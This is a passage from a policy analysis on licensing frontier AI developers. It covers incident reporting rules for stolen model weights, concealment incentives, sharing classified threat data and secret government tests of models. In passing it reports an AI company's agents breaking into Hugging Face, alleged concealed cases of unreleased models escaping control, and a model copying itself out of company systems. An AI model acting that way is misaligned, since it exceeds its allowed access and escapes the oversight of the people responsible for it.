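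| Defense contracts | Cyber incident affecting defense information, including a possible disclosure | 72 hours from discovery | Defense Department | Contract remedies, False Claims Act |
| Nuclear licenses | Loss, theft or suspected attempted theft of nuclear material | 1 hour from discovery | NRC | Fines, loss of license |

The reporting duties in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) begin only when a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for that rule. Its 2024 proposal would cover larger companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it would probably apply to frontier developers.

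The AI Kill Switch Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The department could use that power only after learning of a dangerous system. If a model had been stolen, a shutdown order would stop the developer's copy but leave the stolen one running.

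Reporting deadlines have become shorter. The House discussion draft of June 2026 allowed 15 days, as California does, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, its successor, allows 72 hours. California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also require developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

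Even a 72-hour reporting deadline is far too long to help stop a theft in progress, which may take only a few hours. Nuclear licensees have one hour to report a theft because the police may still be able to catch the thief with the material. When model weights are stolen, the first hours matter mainly because logs may soon be overwritten and another developer may have the same flaw. A license could therefore require a phone call on the first day, when the company knows little, and a fuller report later.

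The required contents of a report range from a few lines to the findings of a full investigation. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a report must give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could require further details by regulation, and developers could amend a report as they learned more. The EU code asks for the chain of events, the company's response and a root cause analysis. Signatories send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Defense contractors must preserve images of the affected computers for at least 90 days and give government investigators access to them on request. A license should copy the defense rule, because investigators need those images to check the company's account.

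Anyone who reads a report also learns where the developer's defenses failed. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to officials with a specific need to know, but any state attorney general could opt in to receive the same reports, so copies might end up on dozens of state networks. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, applies a similar need-to-know limit to reports about internal use of models. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law.

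The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is uncertain what will follow from a report to California's emergency office, and that the public may never see the report. An emergency office can respond to a flood or a chemical leak, but it can do little about a foreign intelligence service that has a copy of a model. The FBI and CISA could do more, so a licensing agency should pass a theft report to them the same day. The agency should also accept a single form that serves every government involved, because the staff who would fill in separate forms are the ones who should be investigating the theft.

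### Why the trigger matters most

A short reporting deadline doesn't help if the law doesn't count the event as an incident. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model and secretly uses it to find flaws in other countries' software. The developer notices the theft the next morning. Nobody has died or been injured, so SB 53 does not require a report. If the stolen model contributes to a death two years later, the developer will probably never learn of the connection. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the definitions in New York's and Illinois's laws also require actual harm, so those laws have the same weakness.

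The condition may have been meant to spare the states trivial reports. It makes some sense for a faulty product, where harm is the sign that something is wrong. But with stolen weights, a warning is most useful before any harm occurs.

The FRONTIER Act drops the harm condition for model weights. Its July text from the U.S. House of Representatives treats unauthorized access as an incident even if no one steals a copy. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill by Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran, goes further. Its text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) covers evidence that someone has exfiltrated or materially compromised the weights, and also attempted thefts that had a "credible prospect" of success in the developer's reasonable judgment. Developers would have seven days to notify the Commerce Department, which would have to tell Congress about the most serious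 threats within 48 hours, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

Failed attacks are worth reporting because the same attack may succeed against another company. But Moran's bill leaves the developer to judge whether an attempt was credible, and a company that has just repelled an attack may trust its defenses and decide that the attempt wasn't credible.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting trigger is too narrow in one way and too broad in another. It covers unauthorized access to weights, which the bill defines as parameters of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Stealing only the decryption key or an unpublished training recipe would not trigger a report. Stealing the mid-sized student model in the earlier example wouldn't either, because its developer had distilled it with a fifth of that computing power, even though the model is capable. But if an engineer opened a colleague's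 checkpoint for a legitimate experiment without the right approval, the bill, read literally, would require a federal report within 72 hours.

A license could require the developer to report any security event involving an asset on the license's protected list, with the timing set by the event's seriousness. The developer would immediately report any suspected exfiltration, any outside intruder who reached a protected asset, and any loss of a key. It would log minor breaches of access rules by employees and send the log to the agency every quarter. Inspectors could check a sample of the log for serious events that the developer had labeled minor.

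### An unexplained transfer

Any reporting trigger is hardest to apply when it is unclear whether a theft has happened. Suppose model X has one trillion weights. On Monday morning, the security team finds that 540 gigabytes left a research cluster over the weekend for an address nobody recognizes. The data was encrypted, and the server has already overwritten its detailed logs. The transfer could have been a copy of X, which would take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. It could also have been a batch of video of about the same size that a contractor was expecting, but the team can't reach the contractor by phone.

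| Rule | Must the developer report? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | No | No known harm |
| EU code | Probably, within 5 days | A reasonable suspicion is enough |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Unclear | The facts may not yet support a reasonable belief that anyone reached the weights |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, within 7 days | A transfer of the right size is some evidence of exfiltration |
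| CIRCIA | Unclear | It also requires a reasonable belief |
| Defense contract | Yes, within 72 hours, if the cluster held defense information | A possible disclosure counts, but ordinary commercial weights are not defense information |
| Nuclear license, for an equivalent discrepancy | Yes | The plant must report an alarm it cannot explain in time |

It is not certain that the EU code requires a company to report the theft of its model's weights. The duty to report depends on whether the model's involvement led to the breach, which fits a model that copies itself out of the company's systems better than one that a person steals. But a company that didn't report a theft for this reason would be taking a risk, because the code explicitly lists exfiltration of weights.

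A more serious problem with the FRONTIER Act's test is that the developer decides how hard to look for the facts. The test is whether those facts are sufficient, so a developer cannot avoid the duty to report by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion. But if it closes the investigation on Monday afternoon with a note that the transfer was probably video, the 72 hours may never begin. A more careful company that spent the week recovering deleted logs might find that it had a duty to report.

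Nuclear plants with weapons-usable material follow a better rule for such cases. Each plant's accounting plan sets a time limit for explaining an alarm. If the plant cannot explain the alarm in time, it must tell the NRC, generally within 24 hours, whether or not its staff believe a theft occurred.

The same rule would work for data leaving a weight enclave. At 1 bit per weight, the smallest copy of X that a thief could plausibly use is 125 gigabytes. A license could require the developer to file a report whenever more than a tenth of that, 12.5 gigabytes, left within 30 days and the developer could not explain it within 24 hours. Counting over 30 days would catch a thief who sent a little each night. The developer would also have a reason to keep better logs, because it would not have to report transfers it could explain.

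Such a rule would produce false alarms. If five licensees each had two unexplained transfers a month, the agency would receive 120 reports a year, which a small staff could handle. The rule would not suit a busy public service, which sends customers a terabyte a day. The developer of such a service would have to rely on checks of the model's answers, and alarms from those checks could also trigger a report.

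### The known incidents

The public record of security incidents at frontier developers is short, and most of it came from journalists, outsiders and victims.

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees and the board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. *The New York Times* reported the intrusion in July 2024.

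OpenAI may have been right that the hacker was not working for a state, but it decided this without involving the agencies best able to check, and a state can work through people who appear to be acting alone. None of the laws or bills written specifically for frontier AI would clearly have required OpenAI to report the incident, because the hacker took ideas but not model weights.

The best-documented case of unauthorized access to an unreleased model occurred in 2026, when contractors used Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of it through an outside tip. The contractors never had the weights, so the FRONTIER Act's clause on weights would probably not cover the case. A license should list unauthorized use of a restricted model as a separate kind of incident.

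In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, and OpenAI published its account five days later. In a release archived by Capitol Releases, Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The state laws' clauses on weights did not apply because nobody had stolen any. SB 53 also covers loss of control of a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act would cover loss of control even without such harm, though the July text does not define "loss of control".

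The Hugging Face case also shows the value of taking reports from outsiders. The victim had its own logs and its own reasons to speak, and the developer could not keep the incident secret once the victim knew. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but it would require the Under Secretary to review only the reports from developers. A licensing agency should have to read reports from victims and cloud companies too.

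Some advocates believe there are more incidents than the public knows about. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations accused AI companies of withholding information about cases in which unreleased models escaped control (ARI, 2026). The organizations use this accusation to argue for binding standards, but their letter does not document specific concealed incidents, so it is weak evidence of how many there are.

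### Thefts that nobody notices

Developers cannot report a theft they have not detected, and victims of hacking often learn of it from someone else. The security company Mandiant found that 57 percent of the organizations whose intrusions it investigated in 2024 first heard from an outsider, such as the police or the attackers themselves. That figure excludes intrusions that nobody discovered. Spies who copy weights have no reason to reveal the theft, unlike criminals, who must do so to demand a ransom.

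Even a large, experienced company may never find out how a theft happened. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, because it had paid for extra logs and written its own alert. Microsoft later published a theory that the hackers had taken the key from a file created when a system crashed. In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, reported that Microsoft had found no such file containing the key, had taken months to correct its public account, and still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Model weights are much larger than a key, so stealing them should leave more traces, but only on systems that record outgoing traffic.

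The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of the number of thefts. If developers detect a fifth of thefts and report half of the ones they detect, each theft has a 10 percent chance of reaching the agency. The chance that five thefts would produce no report at all is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent.

If developers doubled their detection rate, the expected number of reports would double even if the number of thefts stayed the same. An agency that penalized developers for that increase would be penalizing them for monitoring better.

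California's first annual summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, under Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Because the state requires reports of stolen weights only after an injury, several thefts could occur without appearing in the summary. A licensing agency could learn more by testing detection directly with mock attacks and publishing how often developers noticed them.

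### When an honest report can cost a license

A licensee that discovers a theft knows something the agency does not, and telling the agency may end its business. Suppose reporting would cost the company R, and concealment would cost it C if somebody found out, which has a probability of q. A company that cared only about money would report if

R < q × C.

Suppose a developer that concealed an incident had a 10 percent chance of being discovered. If reporting the incident would lead to a suspension that cost $2 billion, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $20 billion to deter it. If reporting did not put the license at risk and cost only $50 million in disruption and lost customers, a penalty above $500 million would be enough.

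The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $1 million a day would total $365 million for a theft that a company hid for a year. At a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $36.5 million, so silence would still be cheaper than reporting. At 20 percent, it is $73 million, and reporting would be cheaper. Inspections, preserved logs and rewards for whistleblowers all raise the chance of discovery. The state maximums of $1 million to $3 million per violation are too small to affect this calculation much, unless a court counts many violations. Executives also care about their reputations, their colleagues and the law, so many would report anyway, but a license should not depend on that.

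Uber's experience shows how scrutiny can encourage a company to conceal a breach. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million of its users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a program meant for honest researchers and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The breach came to light a year later only because the company changed its leadership and the new management disclosed it. Uber paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. He received three years of probation. The case may deter other security chiefs from concealing breaches, since Sullivan was personally liable.

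Aviation regulators have had more success by protecting people who report. In the United States, pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty, except for deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. The FAA started the program in 1975 but handed the reports to NASA a year later, because pilots were unlikely to confide in the agency that could take away their licenses. The program now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

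A 2001 Danish law required pilots and air traffic controllers to report incidents and protected them from punishment for what they reported. It also imposed fines for failing to report and for breaching confidentiality. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The number of actual incidents is very unlikely to have grown 60-fold, so most of the increase must have been incidents that would previously have gone unreported.

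These results from aviation apply better to near misses than to thefts. Near misses include failed attacks, exposed keys and approvals that somebody bypassed without taking anything. An air traffic controller who reports a mistake risks a reprimand, but a developer that reports stolen weights may lose customers, investors and its lead over rivals, and no agency can protect it from those losses. A separate body without power over licenses could collect reports of near misses, remove the names and send the lessons to every developer.

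Protection from penalties also encourages companies to report violations, but mainly when a regulator is watching them. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of its fines for companies that find violations through their own audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. In a 2008 study of the policy, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them, so leniency without inspections would probably have produced fewer disclosures. AI developers, too, will probably be more willing to report incidents that they expect an examiner to find anyway.

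US cybersecurity rules contain some protections for companies that report incidents, which a license could adopt. Under defense procurement rules, a reported incident is not by itself evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate. CIRCIA generally prevents regulators from basing enforcement action on information they obtained solely from a company's report to CISA, and it bars lawsuits based solely on the act of reporting.

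A licensing agency could not protect companies that report incidents quite as fully as CIRCIA does, because it needs to act on what it learns. If a report shows that the weights are still exposed, the agency has to be able to order the developer to disconnect the system or postpone its next training run. It could promise that a prompt and complete report would not itself lead to a fine or revocation, and that any later decision on the license would depend on how secure the developer is after repairs. The promise should not cover faults that inspectors had already told the company to fix, or reports made after a journalist has contacted the company about the incident.

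The developer will still suspect, correctly, that reporting a theft will bring inspectors who find other problems. But the agency can make concealment riskier than reporting. A company that lost its weights despite reasonable defenses could keep its license if it reported the theft. Deliberately hiding a theft could be grounds for revocation even if the security lapse was minor, and executives who signed a false statement could face prosecution.

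## Classified and controlled information

Much of what the US government knows about how foreign intelligence services steal data is secret, and a developer needs some of that knowledge to defend its weights. The licensing agency in turn needs the developer's security plan, which would help any thief who obtained it. Officials with security clearances and engineers who mostly lack them therefore have to share secrets with each other.

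### What each side has to share

| Information | Direction | Who may receive it | Where the recipient may keep it | If nobody at the company has a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat warnings drawn from spying | To the developer | Cleared employees who need it for their work | Approved safes, rooms and networks | Officials must write an unclassified version or withhold the warning |
| Attack indicators, such as internet addresses that hackers use | To the developer | Usually any security team, sometimes with limits on passing them on | Ordinary monitoring tools | No effect, unless the indicators are classified |
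| Results of secret tests | To the developer | Cleared employees who need them | Approved safes, rooms and networks | The company may learn the verdict but not the reason |
| Security plans and unrepaired flaws | To the government | Named agency staff and inspectors | An isolated agency network | No effect, unless the government classifies the plan |
| Access to weights | To the government | Named testers | Preferably the developer's own weight enclave | Testing can go ahead, but testers cannot explain classified findings |

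Threat warnings cause the most trouble. Suppose the NSA learns from an intercepted message that hackers have found a way around the software an AI developer uses to limit outgoing data. The warning is classified because naming the software could reveal the intercept. The developer's security chief has a clearance and is told about the flaw, but is not allowed to tell the four engineers who maintain the software and could fix it. None of the engineers has a clearance, and two are foreign citizens, who are rarely allowed to see classified information.

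Officials can write a version of classified information that omits the source and tells the engineers only which component to check. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, lets the head of an agency disclose classified information to people without clearances in an emergency that threatens lives or the homeland. In 2013, the FBI gave bank security staff one-day clearances and briefed them by video at more than 40 of its offices about a wave of attacks on their websites.

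A license could require each developer to have a few employees with security clearances, including at least one engineer who can change the weight enclave. A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months on average, so the developer would have to apply well before it had a covered model. The statute should also bind the government. For example, it could require officials who issue a classified warning to supply, within a day, an instruction that uncleared engineers can act on.

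Developers can receive more general advice without a clearance. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), from the Office of Josh Gottheimer, describes a bill that would have the NSA write a security playbook for AI developers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a June 2026 presidential memorandum directs the NSA and several departments to help companies secure data centers and advanced AI, and this help could include sharing information.

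### The existing legal categories

Classified information has three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), depending on how much damage disclosure would do to national security. Readers must have a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know. Executive Order 13526 allows classification only of information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so a security plan that a developer writes for its own commercial systems ordinarily cannot be classified.

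Controlled unclassified information requires no clearance. Anyone with a lawful government purpose may generally see it, though some types carry stricter limits. The agency's copy of the developer's plan would probably fall into this category as confidential business information. The developer's copy would not have the same federal protection, because the category excludes a private company's own records.

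Congress closed this gap for nuclear plants in 1980 with a category called Safeguards Information. It covers a licensee's own security plans, alarm layouts and guard orders, along with inspection findings about weaknesses that the plant has not yet repaired. Section 73.21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations imposes the duty to protect this information, and Section 73.22 sets the detailed rules for power plants and the most dangerous material. Under Section 73.22, people need a reason to see the information, an FBI criminal history check and a finding that they are trustworthy. They must lock it in a security container when it is unattended and keep it off any network that unauthorized people can reach. Section 73.23 sets lighter rules for sites such as research reactors, where a locked file drawer is enough.

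Parts 25 and 95 of the same title cover nuclear licensees that need access to classified information. Under Part 25, a licensee asks the NRC to clear particular employees. Part 95 covers the company's facility clearance, its foreign ownership, and the storage of classified information on its premises. A regulator can therefore arrange clearances for companies that have no defense contract. An AI licensing agency would need the same power to share classified threat warnings with developers.

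Safeguards Information is the best model for a developer's security plan. It protects the licensee's own documents wherever they are, and it does not require US citizenship, so foreign engineers could still read the plans for systems they maintain. The 1980 law behind it requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to apply only the minimum restrictions needed. Classifying the plan would exclude many of the people who have to carry it out.

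Congress would have to create a similar category for AI, and the storage rules would have to change because part of an AI developer's security plan exists as configuration files on thousands of servers, which engineers edit every day. The strict rules should cover unfixed security flaws and descriptions of possible routes to the weights, while lighter rules would be enough for the rest.

The NRC also uses the two categories together. Its detailed guidance on the sabotage threat is Safeguards Information, so vetted staff at power plants don't need a security clearance to learn what they must defend against. Its guidance on theft of weapons-usable material is classified. An AI agency could likewise base its description of the attacker on secret intelligence and give developers a controlled version that leaves out the sources.

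### Secret tests in current practice

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The result determines which models are "covered frontier models", a decision made by the NSA's director, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners get the model.

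Hess (2026) wrote in August, in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for these reviews and that open-weight models from US companies were reportedly exempt. The benchmark is also secret, so, as Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by taking part. That might be tolerable for a voluntary review, but a license condition that carries penalties needs a published threshold. Without one, a developer could break the law without knowing that its duties had begun.

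Government testers also work under agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing center evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

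Work on nuclear risks shows that engineers without security clearances can use guidance drawn from classified knowledge. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, gave Anthropic a list of warning signs to look for in conversations about nuclear technology. The list was written at a classification level that Anthropic's technical staff could see, so they did not need to know the weapons secrets behind it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a filter it built from the list sorted dangerous from harmless conversations with 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests.

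Two bills would make access compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced one, the American AI Security Act, on September 18, 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, it would require developers to give the NSA full access to the most powerful models before release, so that the agency could test how useful they are for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

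The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Warner, would require a developer to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then share nonbinding guidance with the developer. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the bill does not explain how companies would take part in a classified review or settle disagreements about the results.

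Neither bill's testing would examine whether a thief could steal the model from the developer, so a license would need that check as well. The tests could still help decide which models the license covers.

### Where a secret test should run

To run a secret test of a model on its own computers, the NSA needs a copy of the weights. If the developer runs the test instead, its servers receive the questions, which might describe unpatched software flaws. The developer could also keep the questions and train its next model to pass.

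Cleared officials could test a model on classified questions in a sealed room in the developer's data center, without the weights leaving the building or the developer keeping the questions. The developer would load the weights onto a few servers with no outside connection. The officials would bring the questions on an encrypted drive, run the test and leave with the scores. Staff from both sides would then watch as technicians erased the servers and destroyed any storage that had held the questions. The room would need government approval for classified work, and some tests of hacking ability would need a large simulated network inside it.

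This arrangement leaves open how to explain the result to the developer. If model X fails, its developer may need to know whether the model found one dangerous flaw or fifty before deciding what to change. The agency should have to give cleared employees the evidence and everyone else enough detail to repeat the repair test. It should also appoint a cleared reviewer outside the NSA to hear objections, because the NSA would otherwise judge complaints about a test it wrote and graded itself.

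### Whether the government could control research ideas

Protecting a training recipe that a developer wants to keep secret raises few constitutional problems. Companies already bind employees with confidentiality agreements, and a license could require secure storage and limited access. Constitutional problems arise when the government forbids publication by a researcher who wants to share the recipe, or by an outsider who discovered the same method independently.

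The strongest legal precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which defines "restricted data" to include all information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their material unless the government has declassified it. Unlike the ordinary classification system, the act covers information that private parties develop with their own money. Lawyers call restricted data "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. In 2001, the Energy Department applied the act to SILEX, a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed.

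The main test of the act's power over publishers came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article might contribute to nuclear annihilation, whereas the courts could later restore the magazine's rights if he had wrongly blocked it. About six months later, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine printed the article that November. No appeals court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

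The case supports both sides of the argument about AI. Warren accepted that the danger was serious enough to justify the ban even though a reader would have needed a large industrial program to build the bomb, so a court might not reject an AI rule merely because a thief would need chips and engineers to use a method. But the ban failed in practice because other people could assemble the same facts, and AI researchers regularly rediscover one another's methods.

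A law that created an AI version of "restricted data" would face a high constitutional barrier. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A method that halves the cost of training would rarely meet that test, because it has many harmless uses and any disaster would depend on other people's later choices. The paper calls research classification a sound policy, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on AI development. Its warning about the legal obstacles is therefore more persuasive than the same warning from a company resisting regulation.

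Weights are probably easier to control than ideas. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects algorithms but not weights. They cite, among other evidence, the case of Daniel Bernstein, who challenged a license requirement for publishing his encryption software. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code was speech, but the case set no binding precedent. Programmers can use source code to explain methods to each other, but a person can learn very little from reading a trillion weights.

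The government has narrower tools for privately developed methods. The Invention Secrecy Act lets it keep an invention secret, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. Export controls can cover unpublished technology, but they generally exempt published research. A license could require a developer to notify the agency before it publishes an entry on its register of algorithmic secrets. The agency would then have perhaps 30 days to seek a voluntary delay or a court order. Courts would be more likely to accept a short pause with quick judicial review than an indefinite ban, though even the pause would invite a legal challenge.

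Scientific secrecy has sometimes worked. Mark and Scher recount that in 1940 physicists in the United States voluntarily withheld their finding that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can continue. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded from this that a bomb program was under way and wrote to Stalin. AI companies already publish little about their best methods, so government secrecy would add less than secrecy did in 1940 and would mostly affect universities and open research groups.

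Capable models also complicate the older rules on nuclear secrets. The ATOMIC Act, a House bill of August 2026, would have Energy Department laboratories test large models for nuclear risks before release. If a model generated restricted data, the bill would count that as an "AI nuclear incident", according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). A model might work out a weapon detail from public sources, as Morland did. The developer's chat records would then contain nuclear secrets on uncleared servers, and its staff would have to ask someone with a clearance to confirm this.

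### Standards that outsiders cannot judge

Officials have good reasons to keep test questions secret, since developers could train models to pass a published test and attackers could learn from the questions. But these reasons do not justify hiding the rules of the review, such as who decides, how long the decision takes and how a developer can appeal. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, compares the American threshold, which outsiders cannot see, with the EU AI Act. The act's Articles 91 and 92 set out in public law when European officials can demand information and evaluate a model.

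The launch of GPT-5.6 shows how little the public can learn about an American government decision. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. About two weeks later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a secret process like this would let a president favor one company, or give one political party early access to a model. The center, a liberal advocacy group, presents these abuses as possibilities, not as things that have happened. Still, under the current rules, outsiders could not tell a fair decision from a corrupt one. The center wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

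Clearance requirements also limit who can help shape the rules. Warner's bill would create a board of officials and outside experts to develop evaluations and recommend security measures. Members would need Top Secret clearances, and anyone who failed to get one would lose the seat. Cleared members could base their advice on intelligence about attackers, but the requirement would exclude many foreign researchers and some critics of the government. The bill allows employees of AI developers to join, so some companies might learn about threats that their rivals did not. Members would have to stay out of decisions that directly benefited their employers.

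Researchers would lose access to findings as well. The bill would give outside experts a secure site for testing unreleased models but would limit what they could publish, to protect classified information and companies' proprietary information. The limit for classified information is hard to avoid, but the one for proprietary information is riskier because a developer could label an embarrassing test result proprietary. An independent official should decide disputes over what counts as proprietary, and the limit should expire once the developer has fixed the flaw the test found.

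A licensing agency could publish its threshold, the general types of test, the number of models that passed or failed, and the time each decision took. Judges and a few vetted outsiders could see the rest. In Nuclear Regulatory Commission hearings, people who oppose a nuclear license can already apply for access to Safeguards Information, but they must pass a background check and need the information to make their case.

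### A central store as a target

An agency that collects security plans, test results and weights gives a thief one place to attack instead of several. The Congressional Research Service warns that holding sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

Suppose five developers each have a 5 percent chance of losing their weights in a year, and a government site that holds copies of all five models has a 2 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that a thief steals a particular model rises from 5 percent to

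1 − 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 6.9 percent.

The chance of losing all five in the same year rises from about one in three million to about 2 percent, so the government site could be safer than every developer and still increase the risk of losing everything at once.

In 2014 and 2015, hackers whom US officials linked to China stole background investigation records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. The records included forms on which applicants for clearances had listed their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. In November 2014, the agency's inspector general had reported that 11 of the agency's 47 major computer systems lacked a valid security authorization. If the government held similar files on the engineers who control frontier weights, a foreign intelligence service that stole them could learn whom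 to approach and how to pressure them.

The NSA's security record also matters, because both access bills rely on the agency. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA. Within weeks, attackers had used one of them, EternalBlue, to spread WannaCry to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The NSA probably protects its secrets better than any AI company does, but a stolen copy of its files still did damage far beyond the agency. A statute that gives the NSA access to weights should therefore define access as running tests at the developer's site. If officials can show that a particular test is impossible there, they should take one model at a time and delete it by a fixed date.

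## Cost, open-weight models and how much protection the condition buys

Stealing a model adds little risk once an equally capable one is free to download, so the benefit of a security condition depends on how long frontier models stay ahead of open-weight models. In late 2026, that lead is a matter of months.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. But Moonshot had published Kimi's weights on November 4, so Fable 5.1 was ahead for only 64 days. By the same data, the older Fable 5 may have stayed ahead for up to 148 days. Three months is a reasonable middle figure for the lead.

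The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October estimate for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Both gaps run from the closed model's release, but a thief can strike earlier or later and needs time to get the model running:

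useful lead = months stolen before release + gap after release − months to set up.

The table uses gaps of 3 and 6.5 months, with an assumed setup time of one month for criminals and half a month for a state.

| Thief | When the theft happens | Lead in general ability | Lead in hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Release day | 2 months | 5.5 months |
| Criminals | 3 months after release | None | 2.5 months |
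| State | 3 months before release | 5.5 months | 9 months |

Open-weight models already give criminals a good free alternative to stealing a frontier model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing, by working backward from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. A slightly older version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Two months of somewhat better general ability is little reward for a theft that could occupy ten professionals for several months. A ransom or five months of better hacking tools might justify the effort.

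If criminals steal a model's weights and publish them, defenders lose their time to prepare. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders in April 2026, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months later, a rival's model, GLM-5.3, had similarly strong hacking abilities, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). If Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, attackers would have had the same model when defenders were just starting to look for flaws.

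A state can use a stolen model to do AI research, and the benefit can outlast the model's lead. If the model makes the state's researchers 1.3 times as fast for 5.5 months, they gain about 1.7 months of extra progress, which they keep after free models catch up. The 1.3 figure is an assumption, but AI companies report large effects. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the head of OpenAI's Codex coding product as saying that early access to the company's Astra model moved some plans forward by six months. He was praising his own company's model, though, and product plans are easier to speed up than research.

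The state would also need chips. Liberty reports that the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing power a day at customer prices. For 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year, that comes to $150 million, which a large state could afford if it could get the chips.

### Whether a few months are worth defending

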